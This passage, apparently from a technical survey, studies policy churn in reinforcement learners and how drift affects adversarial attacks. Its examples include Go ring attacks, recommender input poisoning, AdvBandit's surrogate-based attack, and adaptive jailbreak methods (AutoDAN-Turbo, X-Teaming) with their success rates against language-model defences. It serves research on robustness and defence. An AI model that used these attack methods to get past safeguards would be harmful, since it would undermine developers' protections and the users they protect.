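As R2D2 trains, the share of states where its choice differs from an earlier policy's rises quickly and then levels off, generally between 20% and 60%. Policies 100 updates apart differ little more than policies 20 updates apart. If every update instead switched a random 6% of states to a random other action among R2D2's 18, the share would be 69% after 20 updates and 94% after 100. Schaul and colleagues take the leveling off as a sign that churn affects only some states, where the agent keeps changing its choice, while its choices elsewhere stay the same.

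The drift over one update is a poor predictor of the drift over many. Adding up 6% a hundred times gives an upper bound of 600%, which is useless, and even the random-switching estimate is far too high. DoubleDQN varies more from game to game. On Gravitar its changes accumulate as the window grows, while on Skiing the policy changes almost as much over one update as over 100.

### Removing the suspects one at a time

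Churn stayed high when Schaul and colleagues removed an obvious possible cause, the feedback loop between behaviour and data. In this loop, a change in the policy leads the agent to visit different states, and the new data change the policy again. To break the loop, they trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then had it learn only from the play of a frozen policy.

The learning targets were another possible cause of the churn. Q-learning trains each value towards the next reward plus the network's own estimate of what follows, so the targets move whenever the estimates do. Schaul and colleagues replaced these targets with the rewards that the frozen policy went on to collect, but churn stayed about as high as before.

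Freezing every layer of the network except the last cut churn sharply. The values are then weighted sums of fixed features, as in NeuralLinUCB between retrainings of its backbone. Churn increased most when the number of trainable layers went from one to two.

Close scores also contribute to churn. An algorithm called Advantage Learning lowers the estimated values of inferior actions, which widens the margin between the best action and the rest. It reduced churn substantially, as expected, because a greedy choice can switch only if its margin is at most twice the score shift.

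Redundant actions, such as two buttons with the same effect, don't explain most of the agent's switches. Schaul and colleagues tested this by giving R2D2 three identical copies of every action. If redundancy were the cause, most switches should have been between copies of the same action, but they weren't.

However, two actions that differ in general can be equally good in a particular state, so an agent can churn without playing worse. In Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is still high. After the agent had mastered the game, churn concentrated in such states and became rarer where a wrong move would lose the ball.

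Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn requires both noisy updates, for example from small batches or a large step size, and a network in which any update can change the values of all states. Their experiments fit this hypothesis but don't prove it. NeuralUCB uses such a network, but its updates are less noisy because it retrains on all its data every round. A recommender that updates its network on the latest few clicks meets both conditions.

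A greedy learner can also switch constantly without any network. Schaul and colleagues describe a bandit with two nearly equal actions whose estimates start close together and far below the truth. For example, two films might both always bring a reward of 1, with estimates that start at 0 and 0.005. If the learner updates them in turn with a step size of 0.01, the first update raises the first film's estimate to 0.01, ahead of the second, and the next raises the second film's to about 0.015, ahead of the first. Each update puts the updated film in the lead, so the greedy choice changes every time and the policy drifts by 1 per update. A softmax policy at temperature 1 would move by less than 0.003 per update.

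### Can churn be switched off?

Lower step sizes reduce policy churn. When Schaul and colleagues cut the step size to a tenth over 10,000 steps on Catch, the policy changed less after convergence. In a preliminary test on Atari with IMPALA, an agent that learns a randomised policy directly, churn fell to zero as the step size did. On Pong, churn eventually seemed to disappear when the agent took no random actions. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) also describes a late phase of training in which the policy stabilises and the data become nearly stationary.

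These results qualify the finding of lasting churn, but they offer limited reassurance about an agent in use. A developer can reduce the step size to zero at the end of a training run, but a recommender has to keep learning to follow changing tastes, so its step size must stay above zero.

### The chain effect

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a formula for the first of the two ingredients. They define churn more narrowly, as the change in a network's output for inputs that were *not* in the batch it has just learned from. If the network updates on input $x$ with step size $\alpha$ and prediction error $e$, its output at another input $\bar x$ changes by approximately

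$$\alpha\,k(\bar x,x)\,e.$$

The *kernel* $k(\bar x,x)$ measures how much the outputs for $\bar x$ and $x$ depend on the same parameters in the same way. For different inputs, it is zero in a table with a separate entry for each input, but usually nonzero in a network. Suppose a recommender underestimates one user's rating of a film by 0.5, the step size is 0.01, and the kernel between this user and another for that film is 4. One update to reduce the error raises the film's score for the second user by 0.01 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.02. If the film was 0.015 behind the second user's top-scoring film, whose score stays the same, a greedy recommender now recommends it instead, even though the second user did nothing.

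Many agents have two networks, a *critic* that estimates values and an *actor* that chooses actions, and churn in each can cause more churn in the other. An update to the critic changes its value estimates for states outside the batch. The actor then learns from the changed estimates, and its own update changes its actions in still other states. Those actions are used to compute the targets for the critic's next update. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the *chain effect*.

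*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes an agent trained in a maze of rooms where the best route runs through the bottom room. The agent used PPO, which limits updates by a ratio of probabilities. Around iteration 50, its critic began to overestimate the value of positions along the left wall. By iteration 60, the actor had learned to avoid the bottom room, and it never found the best route again. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before moving on to the next did find the best route.

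PPO's limit gave no protection, because it applies only to the states in the current batch. Tang and Berseth point out that an update can stay within the limit on those states and exceed it on others. This also weakens any calculation that starts from a cap on each update. Summing the caps bounds the worst-case drift only if the cap holds in every context, including those the learner didn't train on.

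Their remedy, called CHAIN, draws a second batch of data at each update and penalises changes on it. For a critic $Q_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the learner minimises

$$L(\theta;B_{\text{train}})+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|B_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{(\bar s,\bar a)\in B_{\text{ref}}}\big(Q_\theta(\bar s,\bar a)-Q_{\theta_{\text{prev}}}(\bar s,\bar a)\big)^2,$$

where $L$ is the usual training loss, $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the second batch, $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ are the parameters one update earlier, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term restrains the actor. On a simplified version of the game Breakout, the penalty significantly reduced both the churn in values and the share of greedy actions that changed.

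CHAIN often improved learning as well. With networks four times the usual width, PPO scored about 3,000 on a simulated four-legged robot without CHAIN and 4,900 with it. But on one maze task with a fixed dataset, penalising churn in the critic lowered the score from 74 to 67.

Schaul and colleagues also found that churn helps agents explore, which seems to conflict with these gains. DoubleDQN often learned well with no random actions, and often failed completely when they also removed most of the churn from its behaviour. But Advantage Learning churned less than ordinary Q-learning and still scored higher without random actions, so an agent can evidently need some churn and still have far more than it needs.

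CHAIN discourages large steps by comparing the network with its version one update earlier. Small steps can still add up to drift over many updates, which CHAIN's scores don't show.

### When the task changes too

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies agents trained on a sequence of tasks, whereas the game stayed the same in the Atari experiments. One such sequence was five levels of a video game, with two million training steps on each. Such agents tend to suffer a *loss of plasticity*, meaning that the longer they have been learning, the worse they learn each new task. Tang and colleagues found that churn grew as plasticity fell.

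Tang and colleagues use the kernel to explain the link. The kernel's values for every pair of inputs form a table. When the entries off the diagonal are small, the network can correct its output for one input without disturbing its outputs for other inputs. In an agent trained with PPO on the game Starpilot, these entries grew sharply over the sequence of tasks, so each correction disturbed more of the agent's other outputs. They argue that this churn also makes the kernel worse, which leads to more churn.

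Reducing churn helped. Across 16 video games, the average scores added up to 55 for plain PPO and 102 for PPO with a version of CHAIN. Starting each task with a fresh network gave 71, which suggests that churn also does damage within a single task. In two supervised learning tests on handwritten digits, CHAIN helped less than simpler methods that keep the network's weights small or close to their starting values. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because supervised learning has no chain effect.

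*Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* changes the network instead of the training loss, combining a fixed pathway with one that learns. Both works measure success mainly by how well the agent learns, so neither measures how fast its policy drifts in total variation. They do give a reason to doubt that a learner's policy will stabilize over time, because an older network may churn more than a young one if its tasks keep changing.

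### Language models: small changes per token, large changes per response

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this training changes Qwen2.5-32B. They took the trained model's solutions to competition mathematics problems and, at each token, compared its next-token probabilities with those of the original model.

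Their measure is *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JS), which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It limits total variation distance from both sides:

$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}}{\ln 2}\le \mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}}.$$

Changing a distribution from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives a total variation distance of 0.1 and a Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence of 0.011. Meng and colleagues count a token as highly divergent if its JS divergence exceeds 0.1, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.14.

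After training with a method called DAPO, the divergence from the original policy was near zero at more than 83% of token positions. With SimpleRL, which limits updates more strictly, it was near zero at more than 98%. Yet the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 45% with DAPO and to 26% with SimpleRL.

The accuracies give a minimum total variation distance between the original model's distribution over whole responses and each trained model's, because that distance is at least as large as the change in the probability of a correct answer. Averaged over the problems, it is at least 0.37 for the DAPO model and at least 0.17 for SimpleRL. The true distances may be much larger, since two models can write completely different solutions and be right equally often.

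Meng and colleagues then tested how few tokens account for the improvement. They let the trained model write a solution but had the original model choose the token wherever the two diverged strongly. With SimpleRL, replacing about 29 tokens per response, or 5%, lowered accuracy to the original model's 8%. With DAPO, it took about 173 tokens, or 10%. Most of the replacements looked reasonable on their own, but they changed the rest of the solution.

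For an agent that takes many actions in sequence, developers need to measure both the typical change per token and the change in whole responses. With only the per-token figure, they would conclude that the model had hardly changed, and with only the whole-response figure, they could miss that its choices were the same in most contexts.

A stricter limit on updates doesn't always reduce the largest changes. In a controlled comparison on a smaller model, Meng and colleagues tightened the cap on how far an update may raise a token's probability. Fewer tokens changed, but the most divergent ones changed more.

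They also followed the smaller model through training, using the finished model's solutions as fixed contexts. The distance from the original model grew throughout, and fastest at the 5% of tokens that had changed most, while the majority stayed relatively stable. Unlike the Atari measurements, these distances from the starting point don't show how much the policy moved back and forth during training.

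### How much depends on the training method and the test

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, changed many more tokens than reinforcement learning did in the same experiments. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found a similar difference in KL divergence. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model because it learns from responses the model already produces, while supervised fine-tuning can move the model arbitrarily far away.

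Shenfeld and colleagues go further and argue that KL divergence on the new task determines how much the model forgets of its old tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, quotes an $R^2$ of 0.96 from their experiments, which means the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker link between KL divergence and the loss of performance on other tasks than *RL's Razor* did. KL divergence, estimated from 100 examples, had a correlation of 0.52 with that loss ($R^2$ = 0.27). The paper describes the evidence in *RL's Razor* as coming mostly from synthetic tasks. The weaker result is the safer guide for monitoring drift. A developer who measures drift only on the new task may miss changes elsewhere.

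### Changed weights and changed context

Training changes a model's weights, but an assistant can also start to behave differently because its context has changed. Suppose it keeps notes about a user and reads them before each reply. If $x$ is the user's message, $m_t$ the notes at time $t$ and $\theta_t$ the weights, the policy the user meets is

$$\pi_t(a\mid x)=p_{\theta_t}(a\mid x,m_t).$$

When the weights are frozen, this policy has zero drift if the context includes the notes, because the same message with the same notes gets the same probabilities. If the context is only the message, every new note can cause drift, and this is the only drift that an outsider who cannot see the notes can measure.

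By the triangle inequality, the total drift is at most the drift from changing the weights while keeping the old notes, plus the drift from then changing the notes. For example, suppose an assistant recommends a thriller with probability 0.6. The new weights alone reduce this to 0.5, and a note that the user disliked the last three thrillers reduces it to 0.1. The weights account for a drift of 0.1 and the notes for 0.4.

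Updating a learner's weights changes its policy for every user, while adding a note usually changes it for only one. Deleting the note restores the old policy exactly if the weights haven't changed, but further training rarely undoes a weight update. A bound on drift derived from step sizes covers only the weights, even though a single sentence in the notes can change the policy as much as thousands of small weight updates.

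Behaviour can also change when the weights and notes stay the same, as it did when Wu and Xu changed only the software and numerical precision. So a user who notices that a model's answers have changed cannot infer that its provider has retrained it.

### Retraining in the background

Developers of a product that learns from live use can train one copy of the policy on incoming data and serve users from another, which they replace every few hours or days. Training then changes the served policy only at each release, which brings all the drift accumulated since the last one.

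Schaul and colleagues tried a small version of this arrangement with DoubleDQN. They gave the agent a separate network for acting and varied how often that network received the latest weights. Refreshing it about every 1,000 updates kept most of churn's benefit to exploration.

Suppose a greedy recommender gets new weights every 10,000 rounds, and each release changes its choice for 30% of users. Of all windows of 100 rounds, 1% contain a release. The average drift is 0.3 in those windows and 0 in the others, which gives 0.003 over all starting times. The recommender changes abruptly at each release and stays the same in between, so the 0.003 average does not mean that any user experiences a slow, steady change.

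Releasing new versions less often can reduce the total change between releases if much of that change is churn. R2D2's policies differed only slightly more after 100 updates than after 20, so releasing every hundredth version instead of every twentieth would produce a fifth as many jumps, each only slightly larger. If the changes all went in the same direction, as when a recommender follows a lasting shift in taste, less frequent releases would just combine several small jumps into a large one.

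## How well an old attack works on a changed policy

Suppose an attacker alters the recommender's input data about a user, and at round 1,000 the altered input makes the recommender show the attacker's film with probability 0.60. The recommender keeps learning, and the attacker keeps sending the same altered input. If the policy at that input has moved by at most 0.15 in total variation distance by round 2,000, the recommender then shows the film with probability between 0.45 and 0.75.

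This follows from the definition of total variation distance as the largest change in the probability of any event. "The recommender shows the attacker's film" is an event, so its probability cannot change by more than the distance. For an altered input $\hat x$ and the attacker's chosen action $a^*$,

$$\big|\pi_{t+\tau}(a^*\mid\hat x)-\pi_t(a^*\mid\hat x)\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid\hat x),\,\pi_{t+\tau}(\cdot\mid\hat x)\big)\;\le\;D_\tau(t).$$

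The same bound applies to an attacker who only wants to keep the best film off the screen, because "any film but the best" is also an event. If the damage in a round lies between 0 and 1, its expected value also changes by at most the distance.

### Drift can help an attack or leave it alone

The bound has an upper end because learning can help the attacker. In the earlier Thompson sampling example, halving the learner's uncertainty raised the leading action's probability from 0.75 to 0.91. If the attacker's film is the leading action at the altered input, a drop in uncertainty alone makes the attack more reliable.

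A policy can also change a lot without affecting how often the attack works. Suppose the recommender's probabilities at the altered input are 0.6 for the attacker's film, 0.4 for a second film and 0 for a third, and later they are 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The policy has moved by 0.4, but the attack still succeeds with probability 0.6, while the bound guarantees only 0.2.

For a softmax victim, a bound on the odds is more informative than a total variation bound when an attack rarely works. If scores shift by at most 0.1 at temperature 1, the odds of any action change by a factor of at most 1.22, so an attack that succeeded 2% of the time will succeed between 1.6% and 2.4% of the time. The total variation bound for the same shift is 0.05, which allows anything from 0 to 7%. That difference may matter a good deal to an attacker who can try thousands of times.

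All of this concerns a single action. The guarantee weakens if an attack needs the victim to make a series of particular choices, because small differences compound over the steps.

### Measuring drift at the altered inputs

The bound uses the distance at $\hat x$, the input the attacker sends. A developer who measures drift on ordinary users may learn very little about that distance. Suppose the average drift over ordinary users is 0.001. If inputs like the attacker's make up 1% of ordinary traffic, their average drift can be at most 0.1, since anything higher would push the overall average above 0.001. If they make up 0.1% or less, the overall average places no limit on their drift.

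The worst-case drift $D_\tau(t)$ covers altered inputs if the developer takes the maximum over every input an attacker could construct, not just those in the logs. It is easier to save a set of altered inputs and run both versions of the policy on them. If an attack uses many inputs, its average success rate changes by at most the average drift over those inputs.

In a learner that updates while in use, the attack itself can cause drift at the altered input. The recommender treats that input as real and learns from the reward that follows. Suppose it keeps an average reward for each film in each context and recommends the film with the highest average. At the altered input, the attacker's film has averaged 0.6 over 50 tries and the runner-up has averaged 0.5. If every attack brings a reward of 0, the attacker's film falls to 0.5 after ten attacks ($0.6\times50/60$) and drops below the runner-up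 after the eleventh. An attacker could avoid this by using many different altered inputs, though a neural network may apply what it learns from one to the others.

### Margins against a greedy victim

Total variation distance can't be used to predict when a greedy victim will switch to another action. The victim's action scores are more useful, because the attacker's action is sure to keep the highest score as long as every score has changed by less than half the margin between that action and the runner-up. If their scores are 0.80 and 0.60, for example, the attack will keep working while every score has changed by less than 0.10.

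How long an old attack keeps working depends on how the victim learns. An attack with a margin of 0.05 still works after any shift below 0.025. For a running average of 4,900 rewards with standard deviation 0.5, the typical shift is at most 0.007 however long the attacker waits, so the attack will probably last. With a constant step size of 0.01, the typical shift over 100 updates is 0.04, so the attack could easily fail within that time. Both figures assume that the learner has plenty of data at the altered input.

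An attacker who searches for the smallest alteration that works ends up just across the boundary between two recommendations, so nearly any update to the policy could undo the attack. A larger alteration may make the attack more durable, but it is also easier to notice.

### Why different policies can share a weakness

The same attack can work on two recommenders that disagree about every ordinary user. Suppose one favours thrillers and the other comedies, but both add a large bonus for films with many recent ratings. An attacker who inflates one film's count of recent ratings can put it at the top of both lists. The distance between the two policies is 1 at ordinary inputs and 0 at the altered ones.

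In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. One attacker lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo then fails to detect that the group is about to be captured. This attacker loses to amateurs, but it beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned to win with the same strategy.

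Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether KataGo is vulnerable to ring attacks because of its type of neural network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches. They trained a professional-strength program that used a vision transformer instead, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. Because the copies share its blind spot, the program gets little practice in exploiting it or defending against it.

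An old attack may still work on a policy that has changed a great deal, as long as the change did not affect the cause of the weakness. For example, a recommender that learns new tastes may keep its bonus for recent ratings indefinitely, so an attack that exploits the bonus may continue to work.

### Two tests of a retrained victim

In the experiments on game-playing agents, the researchers first attacked frozen victims, then retrained them to see whether the attacks would stop working. Running the old attack on the retrained victim measures how well that attack still works, while training a new attack on it measures how vulnerable the victim still is. The two tests often give opposite results.

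In Gleave and colleagues' robot experiments, retraining the victim stopped most of the old attacker's wins, but new attackers could still beat it. The old attacker had made the victim fall over without touching it, whereas the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. The new attackers also beat the original victim, so the retraining had not created the weakness they exploited.

The protection made victims worse against normal opponents. A victim that trained only against the attacker lost the ability to play a normal opponent. One that trained against both did better, but the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues also tried hiding the attacker's position from the victim. The victim then won 99% of its games against the attacker, but a normal opponent beat it 78% of the time instead of 47%.

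Patching KataGo against Wang and colleagues' first attack took much less work. That attack tricked the program into passing too early, which ended the game while it was behind, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids passing until a pass can no longer affect the result. KataGo could then no longer lose in this way, and it won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without the rule, so it was at most slightly weaker. They then repeated their training method against the patched program and found the ring attack. This attack won all 1,048 test games against the patched program without search, and 95.7% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

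### Go programs that trained against the attack

KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by starting some of the program's practice games from positions that showed the weakness. These made up 0.08% of practice games from December 2022, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues then tested the original attack, which had won 97% of games against a 2022 network. It never beat the strongest network from the end of 2023.

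After further training against the defended program, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% back to 92%. This took 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and the attacker needed only a slight variant of its old strategy. Another attacker found an entirely different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games at a moderate level of search. The developer also added positions from these newer attacks to KataGo's training, but a further ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when that network examined 65,536 positions per move.

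Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which the victim trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the updated victim. With a modest amount of search, each victim could usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers. Each attacker could usually beat all earlier victims. All nine attackers used rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but humans find these differences minor.

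After the ninth round, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate victims. It won 81% of games against the final victim when the victim searched 512 positions per move, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the victim. The nine rounds still helped somewhat, since the final victim was harder to beat at higher levels of search.

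These experiments provide limited evidence about how ordinary drift affects old attacks, because the victims that defeated an old attack had practised against it or against positions based on it. KataGo also kept improving through normal self-play between 2022 and 2024, but its developer added the special positions during the same period, so the results don't separate the two effects. The unchanged ring attack worked against other Go programs, which suggests that general differences in play would not have been enough to stop it.

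The win rates give a minimum for how much the policy changed. When an attacker's win rate falls from 97% to 0%, the distance between the old and new policies' distributions of whole games against that attacker is at least 0.97. But small differences compound over a game, so a drift of only 0.035 at each of 100 moves could allow a fall that large. A long attack's failure therefore doesn't prove that the victim's choices changed much at any single move.

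### Retraining when the attacker is a bystander

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained attackers that take no direct part in the victim's task. In the combat game StarCraft II, these are neutral units that distract or obstruct the victims by moving around nearby, without fighting or helping them.

Peng and colleagues then retrained a team of victims while three attackers kept their old policy. The victims' win rate under attack rose from 0 to 80%, but their win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. (The text and the table name different StarCraft maps.) At these rates, if a share $q$ of games involves the attack, the retrained team wins $0.8q+0.35(1-q)$ of its games and the original team wins $0.95(1-q)$. The retrained team wins more often only if the attack occurs in more than 43% of games.

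Peng and colleagues also tested PATROL, an existing defence that balances resistance to attack against performance in the main task. On the simplest map, victims without a defence won 4% of games under attack, and those with PATROL won 82%. PATROL reduced normal performance only slightly, as its victims still won 98% of games without an attack. When the attackers were retrained, the victims' win rate under attack dropped to 38%. However, Peng and colleagues also changed the number of attackers, which may explain some of the drop.

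### When the attacker's estimates go out of date

When an attack is a rule that computes a new alteration in each state, the attacker's estimates can fail even if the victim still reacts to any given input much as before. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule during training to make agents more robust. At each step, the rule compares up to 40 disturbance strengths and picks the strongest that still leaves the agent a set share of the reward at stake. It uses a neural network to predict how much reward the agent will collect after a disturbance of each strength.

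The network learns its predictions for a reference policy, which lags behind the agent's current policy. As the agent improves, it reaches states that the reference policy seldom visited, where the predictions are unreliable. If they make every strength appear too damaging, the rule picks almost no disturbance and the attack disappears. The rule picks the maximum when every strength appears acceptable, which can make the agent forget what it had learned. Schott and colleagues therefore keep updating the network throughout training. They give this problem as a reason for their design but don't isolate its effect in an experiment, so it remains unknown how quickly the predictions become unreliable.

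An attacker of a contextual bandit would not run into this problem, because the learner's choices don't affect which contexts come next.

Schott and colleagues also found that defences can be specific to an attack's strength. They trained a simulated running robot against disturbances of one fixed strength. It coped well with disturbances of that strength but much less well with considerably weaker or stronger disturbances. Changing an old attack's strength may therefore be enough to make it work again on a retrained victim.

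### Old prompts and new attacks on language models

An adversarial prompt is text that gets a language model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. Its success rate is the probability that the model's response is harmful. When the developer updates the model, that probability changes by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions over whole responses to the prompt. A small average change per token doesn't guarantee that this distance is small.

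Testing whether attack prompts still work after an update requires a control. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 prompts that each work 10% of the time, tries each one once, and keeps the roughly 100 that worked. Only about ten of these will work on a second try, even if the model has not changed. Someone who ran the second try on an updated model might conclude that the update had blocked 90% of the attacks. Rerunning the selected prompts on both the old and updated versions, and comparing the results of those reruns, avoids this mistake.

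*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison between ready-made prompts and attacks that adapt to the model. The ready-made prompts came from a public test set and used methods from 2023 and 2024. The adaptive attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, send a prompt, read the response and revise the prompt, up to a fixed number of tries. The target was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, with and without several defences. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

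| Defence | Ready-made prompts | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2 | 97.9 | 39.9 |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6 | 93.4 | 35.2 |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 3.1 | 17.8 | 7.8 |

Without a defence, the ready-made prompts worked no better than plain harmful requests, which succeeded 25.9% of the time, but the model was still highly vulnerable to new attacks. On two other models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, ready-made attacks hardly ever worked, while adaptive attacks succeeded 16% to 30% of the time. This fits the pattern in Go, where old attacks failed against programs that new attacks could beat. These results don't measure whether prompts survive updates, though, because Le and colleagues did not run the same prompts on earlier versions of these models.

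The two tests can give very different results. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens inputs, stopped about two thirds of the ready-made prompts that would otherwise have worked, but almost none of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks.

### Changing the policy on purpose

A developer might want more drift if it can make an attacker's knowledge go out of date. *Moving-target defence* means deliberately changing a system so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned. A developer could apply this to a policy by switching among several versions or letting one version keep learning.

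The simplest scheme draws one of several policies at random each round. If policy $i$ has probability $w_i$, the victim's overall policy is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(a\mid x).$$

This mixture never changes, so its drift is zero, and an attacker can tune an attack to it as to any other fixed policy. The attack's success rate against the mixture is the weighted average of its rates against the individual policies. If three policies are equally likely, and an attack works 90% of the time on one and 10% of the time on each of the others, it succeeds about 37% of the time overall. If the policies share a weakness and the attack works 90% of the time on each, switching between them at random does not lower its success rate.

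Switching at longer intervals does produce drift, but an attacker who can tell which policy is active may keep a separate attack for each. Either way, the policies need to differ on altered inputs and all perform well on ordinary ones. If one policy has an average reward of 0.9 per round and two others have 0.8, choosing each equally often lowers the average reward by about 0.07 per round compared with always using the best.

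### Switching among drone policies

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, applied policy switching to drones that must avoid moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies their observations. They trained one ordinary policy and four robust ones. During the robust training, an adversary had between 10% and 40% of the control over actions. A form of Thompson sampling then chooses among the five policies, favouring those whose value estimates change least under attack. It discounts old evidence so that it can respond when the attack changes.

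Under a strong attack on its observations, the system produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than standard adversarial training and about 10% more than another robust method. Panda and Guo describe attacks of different strengths, but none that adjusts to the switching. An attacker who trained against the whole system might do better. Their comparisons also come from flights under attack, so it is unclear how much switching reduces performance in normal flight.

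Their theory overstates what the method can do. They argue that the sampler will eventually choose the best policy with certainty as long as the attack stays the same. But each new observation multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.8, so the total weight of the evidence never exceeds that of $1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots=5$ observations. The sampler therefore stays about as uncertain as it would be after five trials, and it keeps trying inferior policies. In another theorem, they conclude that the expected reward will keep rising at a positive rate forever. That is impossible if rewards have an upper limit, and the proof relies on differentiating both sides of an inequality, which is invalid.

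### Defences that keep learning

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) studied an agent that defends a simulated company network. They gave the attacker new abilities, such as flooding machines with traffic and breaking in with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. They trained attackers to use these abilities against the existing defender, then retrained the defender against the new attackers.

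With the new abilities, the attackers disrupted the network's critical server in 43% to 71% of time steps, which fell to between 0% and 8% after the defender was retrained. The defender also practised against two older attackers, which never disrupted the server before or after the retraining. Its penalties against them rose, at worst from 14.9 to 24.9 per episode, but this was far less than the hundreds of points it saved against the new attackers. Potteiger and colleagues report no attacker trained against the updated defender. They tested it only against attackers that had not adapted to it, and retrained game-players tend to pass that test.

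Le and colleagues did let the attackers respond to a defence that keeps learning. Their Self-Evolving Defense gives a language model a memory of written rules and leaves its weights unchanged. After each task, a judge (the same model in a separate role) reads the full record and decides whether the model did something harmful. If it did, the system uses the failure to write a rule about what to look for and how to respond. Before the next task, the system retrieves the most relevant rules and adds them to the model's instructions. Each new rule can change the policy, just as an assistant's notes about a user can.

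AutoDAN-Turbo achieved 98 of 100 harmful goals against the undefended DeepSeek model and 10 against the defended one. Its successes took a median of 11.5 rounds of revision against the defended model, compared with 3 against the undefended one. The defense's memory started empty, so several early attacks succeeded before it held any rules to stop them.

The defence may work because of the rules themselves or because they keep changing. Le and colleagues partly separated these explanations by freezing the memory after the first 100 goals while X-Teaming continued to attack GLM-5.2. Over the whole run, the attack succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% with a memory that kept learning. The frozen rules account for 10 of the 14 percentage points of reduction. The remaining four may not come from unpredictability, because the later rules were also direct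 responses to later attacks. A better test of whether change itself helps would switch among several equally good sets of rules.

The defense had mixed effects on ordinary use. On harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a test of misuse, the DeepSeek model scored 66.9% without a memory, 64.7% with a frozen memory of rules from earlier attacks, and 63.1% when the memory kept updating during the tasks. Some of these tasks involve steps that look suspicious out of context, such as paying an investigator through an anonymous website. The judge marked them as harmful, and the resulting rules then blocked other harmless tasks. The defended model did better on software repairs, solving 68.8% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the undefended model.

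## Attackers that re-estimate the policy as it changes

An attacker who can keep watching the recommender can update its estimate of the policy instead of relying on what the recommender did at round 1,000. AdvBandit, an attack designed by Telikani and Gandomi, fits a new model of the victim every 100 rounds. The model's accuracy depends on how many past choices the attacker uses, because a small sample makes the estimate noisy and a large one includes choices made under an outdated policy.

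### Fitting a surrogate to recent choices

From contexts and choices alone, the attacker fits its surrogate by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what an agent values from what it does. The surrogate gives each item a score, made up of an estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\hat\pi(a\mid x)$. The attacker picks the parameters that make the last $W$ choices as likely as possible, which means minimising

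$$-\sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t}\ln\hat\pi(a_i\mid x_i).$$

In the standard set-up, $W$ is 400 and the attacker refits every 100 rounds. The surrogate fitted at round 1,000 is based on the choices from rounds 601 to 1,000. The attacker uses it until round 1,100, then replaces it with one fitted to rounds 701 to 1,100.

The attacker may falsify the context in 200 of the 5,000 rounds, and does so in rounds where the surrogate predicts a high chance of success and a large loss. It targets the item with the lowest estimated reward and searches for the alteration that makes the surrogate most likely to choose that item, without changing any number in the context by more than 0.3. The attacker runs a second bandit algorithm that adjusts the goals of this search based on earlier attacks.

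Having a surrogate model of the victim helps the attacker. In tests on Yelp restaurant ratings, the victim's total regret was 134 under random alterations, 312 when the attacker used the surrogate to pick the best of 500 random alterations, and 673 with the full search. These results don't show whether the surrogate has to be recent.

### The tracking error

Telikani and Gandomi bound the distance between the victim's current policy and the surrogate with the triangle inequality. If the last refit was at round $t_k$, then

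$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_t,\hat\pi)\le \mathrm{TV}(\pi_t,\pi_{t_k})+\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{t_k},\hat\pi).$$

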